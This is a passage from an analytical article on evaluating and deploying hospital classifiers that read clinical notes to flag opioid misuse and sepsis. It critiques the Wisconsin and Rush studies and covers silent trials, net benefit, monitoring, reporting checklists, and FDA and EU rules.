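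Small hospitals have reason to want this kind of proof because they may see too few cases to test a classifier quickly themselves. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year sees 50 cases of a condition that affects 1 percent of admissions. Precisely estimating a sensitivity near 0.80 takes about 250 cases, or five years of admissions, and the notes may change in that time. Tuning takes even more data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for adapting its newer sepsis model, according to Patel and colleagues. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* questions whether health systems have the staff, oversight and data quality for repeated retraining.

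The opposing view is that no model is ever validated in general. Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper titled *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. On this view, a good result at four hospitals describes only those hospitals in those years, and each new hospital must test and adjust the model. Patel and colleagues recommend first running a model silently on local patients, then budgeting for local validation and monitoring. The strongest evidence for the need for local testing is the first Epic model, which used the same coefficients at two hospitals in one network and had an AUROC of 0.54 at one and 0.72 at the other.

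The evidence for testing these tools locally is stronger than the evidence for tuning them locally. Patel and colleagues argue that the variation between sites shows a need to fine-tune all such tools, but it doesn't show that tuning would fix the problem. Across the four health systems, the older Epic model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the newer one's from 0.82 to 0.92. The newer model did better at every site and varied less, but tuning may not be the reason, because Epic also changed the algorithm and other parts of the design, and the study didn't test the newer model without tuning. The evidence on notes, from SMART-AI, is similar. On the 2020 Rush patients, its AUPRC for opioid misuse was 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the group's earlier classifier. Training on Rush notes may explain the gain, but so may the much larger training set.

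A model tuned on local billing codes can also learn the coders' mistakes, which would look like an improvement when the model is tested locally against the same codes.

A hospital can adjust a classifier without retraining it by choosing a new threshold or recalibrating the scores. This needs far fewer cases than fitting thousands of weights, and is usually enough if the AUROC holds up locally and only the prevalence differs. If the classifier ranks cases poorly, as at the hospital with an AUROC of 0.54, changing the threshold won't fix that, and the hospital has to retrain the classifier or not use it. Whether it adjusts or retrains the classifier, the hospital should do so on one set of its patients and measure the result on another, preferably a later one.

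## Effects on care and the checks needed before use

An accurate score helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does. For example, a classifier might flag a woman whose admission note lists methadone for opioid use disorder, but the alert does nothing for her if the admitting doctor has already called the addiction team. The flag would still count as a success in a test on stored notes. A classifier with a lower AUROC would do more good if it found ten patients whom nobody had noticed. Tests on stored notes could easily rank the less useful classifier higher, because they compare each flag with a label, not with what clinicians would have done without it.

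Frimpong and Hlormenu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, separate predictive performance from clinical effectiveness, such as fewer readmissions, and from implementation outcomes, such as whether clinicians accept a tool and keep using it. They found few tools in this field with evidence beyond predictive performance. The Wisconsin opioid screener is one of those few.

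### One alert, from note to consultation

*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) includes a triage note that the Wisconsin screener scored. A man came to the emergency department with abdominal pain, painful urination and nausea. His past medical history had eight entries, with "Heroin overdose" between a broken finger and a knee complaint. The screener gave him a 0.68 probability of opioid misuse, above its alert threshold of 0.05. Errors can occur at several points between such a note and a consultation.

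The software can't produce an alert until a doctor has written the note. If the doctor writes the admission note at the end of a shift, the alert is hours late, and a patient who has already left gets no alert. After early trials, the Wisconsin team added emergency department notes to the input so that the alert could appear sooner.

Alerts can also affect the score that triggered them. The screener recalculated the risk with every new note, using everything written so far. If a doctor responds to an alert by writing "flagged for opioid misuse, patient denies", the software may well extract a code for opioid misuse, because the team had left negation detection off. The score could then stay high, or rise, with no new evidence.

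The alert went to any inpatient clinician who opened the chart, including those on teams not in charge of the patient. In eight months the screener produced 4,328 alerts for 157 hospital stays. The median was ten alerts per stay and the mean was 28, so a few patients accounted for many of the alerts.

Clinicians dismissed about 90 percent of the alerts without giving a reason. Afshar and colleagues conclude that most dismissals had nothing to do with the model's accuracy, but they can know this only for the 355 dismissals that came with a reason, and in 102 of those the clinician called the alert inappropriate. Before the launch, all six clinicians who answered a survey said the alert was helpful and did not disrupt their work, but six answers were too few to predict how a whole hospital would react to thousands of alerts.

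Clinicians ordered a consultation through the alert in 34 of the 157 stays (22 percent), or one for every 127 alerts. This response rate limits the benefit far more than the classifier's sensitivity does. If a classifier flags 87 of every 100 patients who misuse opioids, as SMART-AI did at Rush in 2020, and clinicians order consultations for 22 percent of those flagged, about 19 of the 100 get one through the alert. Perfect sensitivity would raise that to 22, while a response rate of 50 percent would raise it to about 44.

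Clinicians can also trust a tool too much. A doctor who sees no alert may assume the patient screened negative and not ask about drugs. In Wisconsin, the median time from admission to a consultation order rose from 8.4 to 11.7 hours after the launch. Clinicians may have been waiting for the alert, or the alert may have added late referrals that would not otherwise have happened, which would raise the median without delaying anyone. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. A hospital can check for over-reliance by counting the cases clinicians find among unflagged patients. If that number falls after the launch while the patients stay much the same, clinicians are probably relying on the tool to find cases for them.

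Sending the alert to someone who can act on it may work better than interrupting everyone. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of a hospital system that called the rapid response team automatically. After the change, calls increased and inpatient deaths fell. The system was not a note classifier, and the association does not prove that the calls saved lives, but the design removes the step at which most of the Wisconsin alerts failed.

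### The Wisconsin before-and-after study

Afshar and colleagues compared March to October 2023, when the screener was live on all adult wards, with the same months of 2021 and 2022. The three periods included 51,760 hospital stays, about a third of them in 2023. Before the launch, doctors called the addiction service when they thought it necessary, and they could still do so afterwards. The adjusted odds ratios below account for age, sex, race and ethnicity, insurance and other illnesses. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

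| | 2021 and 2022 | 2023, screener live | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with an addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% | 1.09 (0.93 to 1.28) |
| Stays with medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.87 (0.69 to 1.09) |
| Consulted patients readmitted within 30 days | 13.7% | 7.9% | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.91) |
| Consulted patients with any hospital or emergency visit within 30 days | 37.2% | 28.1% | 0.67 (0.47 to 0.94) |
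| All patients readmitted within 30 days | 13.9% | 14.0% | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

The main question was whether consultations were "non-inferior" with the screener, meaning that their rate had not fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points. They were, but the test was easy to pass. The researchers had expected about 3 percent of inpatients to have opioid use disorder, and the actual consultation rate before the launch was 1.35 percent. A fall to 0.85 percent, over a third fewer consultations, would still have been within the margin. There was also little reason to expect a fall, since the alert was added to the existing way of referring patients. A hospital would want to know whether the screener led to more consultations, but the interval of 0.93 to 1.28 is consistent with either an increase or a decrease.

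The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* says the study showed that consultations prompted by the AI worked as well as those initiated by clinicians. The study did not compare those two groups. Of the 267 consultations in 2023, 233 came about in the usual way. At least 110 of the 267 went to patients for whom no alert appeared, since only 157 stays produced one. Either the screener missed those patients or a doctor called the service before an alert could appear.

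### What the readmission result can bear

The lower readmission rate, the finding that drew attention, is hard to credit to the alerts. Afshar and colleagues estimate that there were 15.6 fewer readmissions than expected. At the earlier rate, the 34 patients whose doctors ordered a consultation through the alert would have had about five readmissions between them. Even if the alert had prevented all of these, it would explain less than a third of the drop.

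The rest must have come from patients whom doctors referred as before. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the repeated alerts reminded staff of what the addiction service offers, which is possible. But one would expect medication to produce such an effect, and its use did not rise. Among consulted patients, the share who received no medication for opioid use disorder rose from 43.5 to 53.2 percent.

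A change in who was referred could also lower the readmission rate, because if an alert brings in patients with milder problems, the average falls even if nobody is better off. The consulted patients in 2023 did have less recorded alcohol misuse (22.5 against 32.0 percent) and less liver disease (5.2 against 10.7 percent). But the 34 alert referrals are too few to account for the fall alone. If none of them had been readmitted, the rate among the other 233 would be 9.0 percent, still well below 13.7 percent.

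A before-and-after design cannot rule out other causes. The earlier periods fell in the covid-19 pandemic, and the drug supply, the wards and the patients all changed between 2021 and 2023. The comparison also pools 2021 with 2022, which hides any decline that was already under way. Afshar and colleagues write that no major change in the hospital would explain the result, but they acknowledge that other changes over time may have influenced it. The result could also be due to chance, because the 2023 figure is based on 21 readmissions. Frimpong and Hlormenu treat the finding as an association, not an effect of the tool.

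The unchanged readmission rate among all patients is not evidence against the screener. Sixteen fewer readmissions among about 17,600 stays would lower the overall rate by 0.09 percentage points, too little for a study of this size to detect.

The cost estimate assumes that the screener caused the fall in readmissions. If it did not, there were no savings. Running the screener for eight months cost $106,100 more than usual care, or $6,801 for each of the 15.6 readmissions avoided. At the US average of $16,300 per readmission, the hospital system would save about $148,000 in that time and recover the $355,700 it spent on development and training after about 19 months. The university's summary puts the savings at $108,800, but that equals 16 readmissions at $6,800 each, so it seems to be the cost of avoiding them.

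### Replacing the nurses' questions at Rush

Rush University Medical Center in Chicago tried using SMART-AI in place of screening by staff. Joyce, Markossian and colleagues (2022) describe the plan in *The Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support Tool Using Natural Language Processing*. For 12 months, nurses and social workers would keep screening patients with questions and questionnaires. For the next 12 months, software would collect each day's notes overnight, score them, and send the addiction team a list of flagged patients by encrypted email every morning.

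Using a list avoids the pop-ups. Based on the 2020 test, Joyce and colleagues expected 39 alerts per 1,000 patients for alcohol, 26 for opioids and 16 for other drugs, and the addiction team accepted that workload. A patient admitted on Monday morning might not appear on the list until Tuesday or Wednesday, though patients at Rush had already been waiting an average of 1.6 days for a consultation.

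Non-inferiority is a sensible aim because the tool replaces work that nurses and social workers would otherwise do. Missed cases also matter more than in Wisconsin, because if SMART-AI overlooks a patient, no nurse has asked the screening question, and only the patient's own doctors can still call the addiction team.

The registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2019), lists an enrolment of 64,996 and dates of September 2022 to September 2024. Rojas and colleagues reported the study in a November 2025 preprint, *Clinical Implementation of an AI Algorithm for Substance Misuse Screening in Hospitalized Adults*. Two features of the study's design affect what can be concluded from its results.

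One problem is that the denominator of the main outcome depends on the screening method, which changed halfway through. The registry defines this outcome as the proportion of patients with a positive screen who then received a brief intervention, treatment or a referral. If nurses find 50 positives in 1,000 patients and the team treats 30 of them, the proportion is 60 percent. If the software flags 64 and the team treats 35, the proportion drops to about 55 percent, although five more patients got help. If a screening method flagged only 20 obvious cases and the team treated 16, the proportion would be 80 percent, although far fewer patients got help. The number treated per 1,000 admissions does not have this problem.

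The other limitation is that, according to the registry entry, the study excludes patients who stayed less than a day, left against medical advice, moved between hospitals, or were dead or barely responsive within 24 hours. The software was meant to reach many of these patients. The protocol also included a comparison of how many patients left against advice, which is impossible if the study excludes them.

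### The decision and its threshold

A hospital that wants to use a note classifier should first write down the decision the tool is meant to change, including who gets the alert, what they should do, by when, and what they would do without it. The decision should be as specific as "An addiction nurse visits each flagged patient on the day of admission", rather than a general goal such as "Find opioid misuse". A specific decision settles many other design choices. In this example, the classifier can use only notes written by the time of the visit, and it should flag no more patients than the nurse can manage. *AI as an intervention* also argues for working backwards from patient outcomes, because the outcome determines what the model should learn.

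The risk threshold for a visit depends on how many needless visits the hospital would accept to reach one patient who needs help. If it would accept up to nine, it should act at a risk of 10 percent or more. At that threshold, each false positive subtracts a ninth of a true positive from net benefit. In the example of 1,000 admissions, net benefit was 0.036 for the classifier, 0 for flagging nobody and −0.056 for flagging everyone.

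A net benefit of 0.036 is equivalent to finding 36 patients per 1,000 with no needless visits. Flagging everyone finds all 50 patients, but at this weighting the 950 needless visits count as much as missing more than 100 patients.

Clinicians rarely agree on the exact rate, but they may not need to, because with the same 80 flags the classifier does better than visiting everyone or visiting no one at any threshold between about 1 and 50 percent. Below that range, visiting everyone would be better. Above it, the flags do more harm than good because half of them are wrong.

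The calculation assumes that clinicians act on every flag. If they responded to 22 percent of flags, as in Wisconsin, and were equally likely to respond to correct and incorrect ones, the net benefit would fall from 0.036 to 0.008. The calculation also leaves out the nuisance of showing the same alert ten times.

### Labels, cases and a silent trial

Next, clinicians who have not seen the classifier's output should create the test set by labeling a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients. They should follow a written rule that fits the decision and specifies, for example, whether an old heroin overdose counts. The sample needs about 250 patients who have the condition to estimate a sensitivity near 0.80.

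Then the hospital should run a silent trial, in which the finished model scores live records but nobody on the wards sees the output. A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on stored notes miss. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model from another field whose AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in its first silent trial. After its developers fixed the problems, it reached 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent data sets.

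The likely faults in a note classifier are ordinary data problems. The model may have been trained on signed notes but receive drafts in live use. A department's notes may arrive six hours late, or never, because its system labels them as a different note type. COMPOSER-LLM's silent trial was reassuring about the first problem because the model coped with unfinished notes.

Hospitals can also use a silent trial to measure how many of the correctly flagged patients clinicians had already found themselves, which cannot be measured cleanly from stored data. Suppose the classifier correctly flags 40 patients and doctors had already called the addiction team for 30 of them. The alert can help at most 10 people, however high the classifier's AUROC. If the number left to help is close to zero, the hospital can stop there and avoid further spending.

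A silent trial can't show whether anyone would respond to the classifier's output. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, which is about software that reads tissue slides, silent running can test accuracy on new cases, speed, reliability and compatibility with the hospital's data, but it cannot directly establish that staff save time. There is also no agreed way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI after deployment, reports that researchers use the term for quite different things and that no formal guidance exists. The hospital therefore has to decide how long to run the trial and what result would be good enough, and it should do so before looking at any data.

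Silent trials can also withhold information that a clinician could have acted on, as *Transforming sepsis management* points out. For opioid misuse, a silent trial of a few months seems tolerable because patients get the care they would have had anyway. In a silent trial of a sepsis tool, however, a reviewer may come across a patient with obvious, untreated sepsis. The hospital should agree beforehand that the reviewer will phone the ward in such cases, even though this slightly spoils the trial.

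### Patient groups

Checks before use should compare both the share of missed cases and the share of false alerts across groups, using labels that do not come from the notes the classifier reads. Frimpong and Hlormenu describe an audit of an opioid-misuse classifier that found systematic disadvantages for some racial groups, and a later method that reduced these gaps. They add that such audits remain uncommon.

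Even if a classifier has equal error rates across groups, care can be unequal if staff treat its alerts differently. For example, a classifier could flag Black and white patients with equal accuracy, but doctors might order a consultation for 30 percent of the flagged white patients and 15 percent of the flagged Black patients. A test of the model would not detect this difference. Response rates by group can easily be extracted from the record system, which logs who dismissed each alert.

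False alerts may also harm some patients more than others. A banner that reads "High Risk for Opioid Misuse" could lead a surgeon to withhold painkillers from someone who needs them, and patients whom staff already suspect of seeking drugs are probably most at risk. Net benefit at a 10 percent threshold gives each false alert a weight of 1/9, on the assumption that it leads to one needless visit. That weight is too low if the false alert instead leaves a patient in untreated pain for a night.

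### Measuring the effect on care

Testing whether the alert improves care requires comparing two otherwise similar groups of patients, one with the alert and one without. Random allocation is the most dependable way to form these groups. A hospital could randomise patients, so that the alert appears for only half of those flagged. It could instead randomise wards, so that a doctor who learns from one patient's alert does not apply the lesson to patients in the comparison group on the same ward.

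Such trials need more patients than most hospitals have. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 13.7 to 7.9 percent, a trial needs about 450 patients in each group. The Wisconsin hospital had 157 flagged stays in eight months, so it would take nearly four years to enrol both groups. This estimate is for a trial in which every flagged patient in the alert group benefits. If only the 22 percent whose doctors respond to the alert benefit, the trial needs about 11,000 patients in each group.

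This is why several hospitals have to cooperate, or else settle for measuring an outcome closer to the alert, such as the number of patients who start treatment. That outcome can improve without any change in later ones. *Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) reports a cluster-randomised trial in which a decision-support tool that did not classify notes increased treatment for opioid use disorder and orders for naloxone (which reverses overdoses). The tool did not change how many days patients stayed covered by medication, or the rates of overdose and death.

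A hospital that cannot randomise patients can still do better than comparing average outcomes before and after the launch. The Rush protocol plots the outcome month by month and fits a segmented regression, so that a trend that began before the launch isn't mistaken for an effect of the tool. Introducing the alert on a few wards at a time, in random order, is even better, because the wards that don't yet have it show what would have happened in the same month without it.

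### Monitoring, and when to switch off

Once a classifier is in use, its effects on care change the data used to evaluate it. For example, a sepsis tool might raise 80 alerts in a hospital with 50 sepsis cases, and 40 of those alerts might be correct. If the alert leads to treatment early enough to prevent organ failure in ten of those 40 patients, those ten never meet the Sepsis-3 criteria and appear in the monitoring report as false alerts. Measured PPV then falls from 0.50 to 0.38, and measured sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.75.

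Alerts can also make the PPV look higher than it is. If an alert leads a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics in a patient with long-standing kidney disease, the program that computes the label may then count the patient as having sepsis. Eight such patients would raise the apparent PPV to 0.60. A developer who retrains the model on these records is training it partly on the effects of its own alerts. Comparing the live figures with those from the silent trial, when no alerts were shown, helps to detect both distortions. So does withholding alerts for a small random share of flagged patients, where that is ethical.

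Some patients may say less in their admission interview if they learn that software scans it for signs of drug use, which would leave both the classifier and the doctor with less information. Frimpong and Hlormenu cite a 2025 survey of 357 patients in which those who felt stigma were less willing to share information about their substance use outside the place that treated them.

At a minimum, the hospital should track the number of alerts per day, the share that clinicians act on, and the PPV in a regular sample of charts. It should also rerun the classifier on a fixed set of labelled notes after every change to the software or to a note template. The Rush protocol provides for monthly data checks and a report to an independent safety board every six months. In Wisconsin, analysts looked at which medical concepts had driven the scores. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling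 for such oversight but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adjust or retire their models.

From the beginning, the plan should include a rule for switching the tool off, before anyone's reputation is tied to it. Net benefit is negative whenever the positive predictive value (PPV) is below the risk threshold for alerting, so a tool that should alert at a 10 percent risk does more harm than good once fewer than one in ten alerts is correct. A hospital that expects a PPV of 0.50 should act sooner. It could review 50 alerts each quarter and suspend the tool if 15 or fewer are correct. If the true PPV were 0.50, a result this low would occur by chance in about three of every 1,000 reviews.

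The plan also has to specify who can switch the tool off at night and what replaces it. In Wisconsin, doctors would keep referring patients as they always had, but at Rush someone would have to bring back the nurses' questions.

### Reporting standards

Researchers have agreed on checklists for each stage of this work. These checklists mostly list what a paper must disclose, and a hospital can use them as questions for a vendor.

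| Standard | Applies to | Asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Papers that develop or test a prediction model | Source of the patients, definition of the outcome, reasons for the sample size, handling of missing data, performance with intervals, fairness |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | The same for large language models | Also the exact model version, the prompts, and how people checked the output |
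| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Readers judging someone else's model | A verdict on the risk of bias and on relevance to the reader's own patients, covering participants, predictors, outcome and analysis |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in live care | How clinicians used the tool and how often they followed it, changes to the tool during the study, errors and harms |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Version of the algorithm, handling of poor or missing input, how the output entered into decisions, analysis of the tool's errors |

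DECIDE-AI suits most hospitals that are trying a note classifier for the first time. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI scribes, describes DECIDE-AI as meant for tools that change during live use, work with people and need safety monitoring.

A completed checklist doesn't strengthen a weak design. The supplement to the published Wisconsin study, *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (2025), contains a full CONSORT-AI form. Every entry for random allocation, concealment and blinding is marked "n/a", since the study had none of them. The entries are accurate, but a reader who sees only that the study followed a standard for randomised trials could easily assume it was randomised.

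### US and EU rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information, such as a patient's record, to give recommendations to a health professional, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

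The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in guidance issued in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. The 2022 version counted software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device. An opioid alert is less urgent, but it does not easily meet the condition that a doctor be able to review its basis. The Wisconsin model has 12.5 million parameters, and an alert that reports only a high risk gives a doctor little to review. Displaying the line about the heroin overdose would help meet the condition, and would probably help the doctor more than the score does.

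Classifiers that read addiction notes are subject to another US rule, 42 CFR Part 2, which protects records of substance use treatment more strictly than ordinary health records. Frimpong and Hlormenu report that enforcement of its 2024 revision began only in 2026, and that it affects how hospitals may pool and reuse such notes for training.

The European Union has no comparable exemption for software that a clinician can check. Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices, which has applied since 26 May 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An outside body must assess devices in those classes. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and treats AI in such devices as high-risk. Its requirements include risk management, logging and human oversight, and the people overseeing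 a system must be aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it to August 2028.

FDA authorisation is weak evidence that a tool improves care. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, fewer than 10 percent of FDA-authorised AI devices have support from prospective trials. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, only 61 percent of the US hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 percent had checked them for bias.
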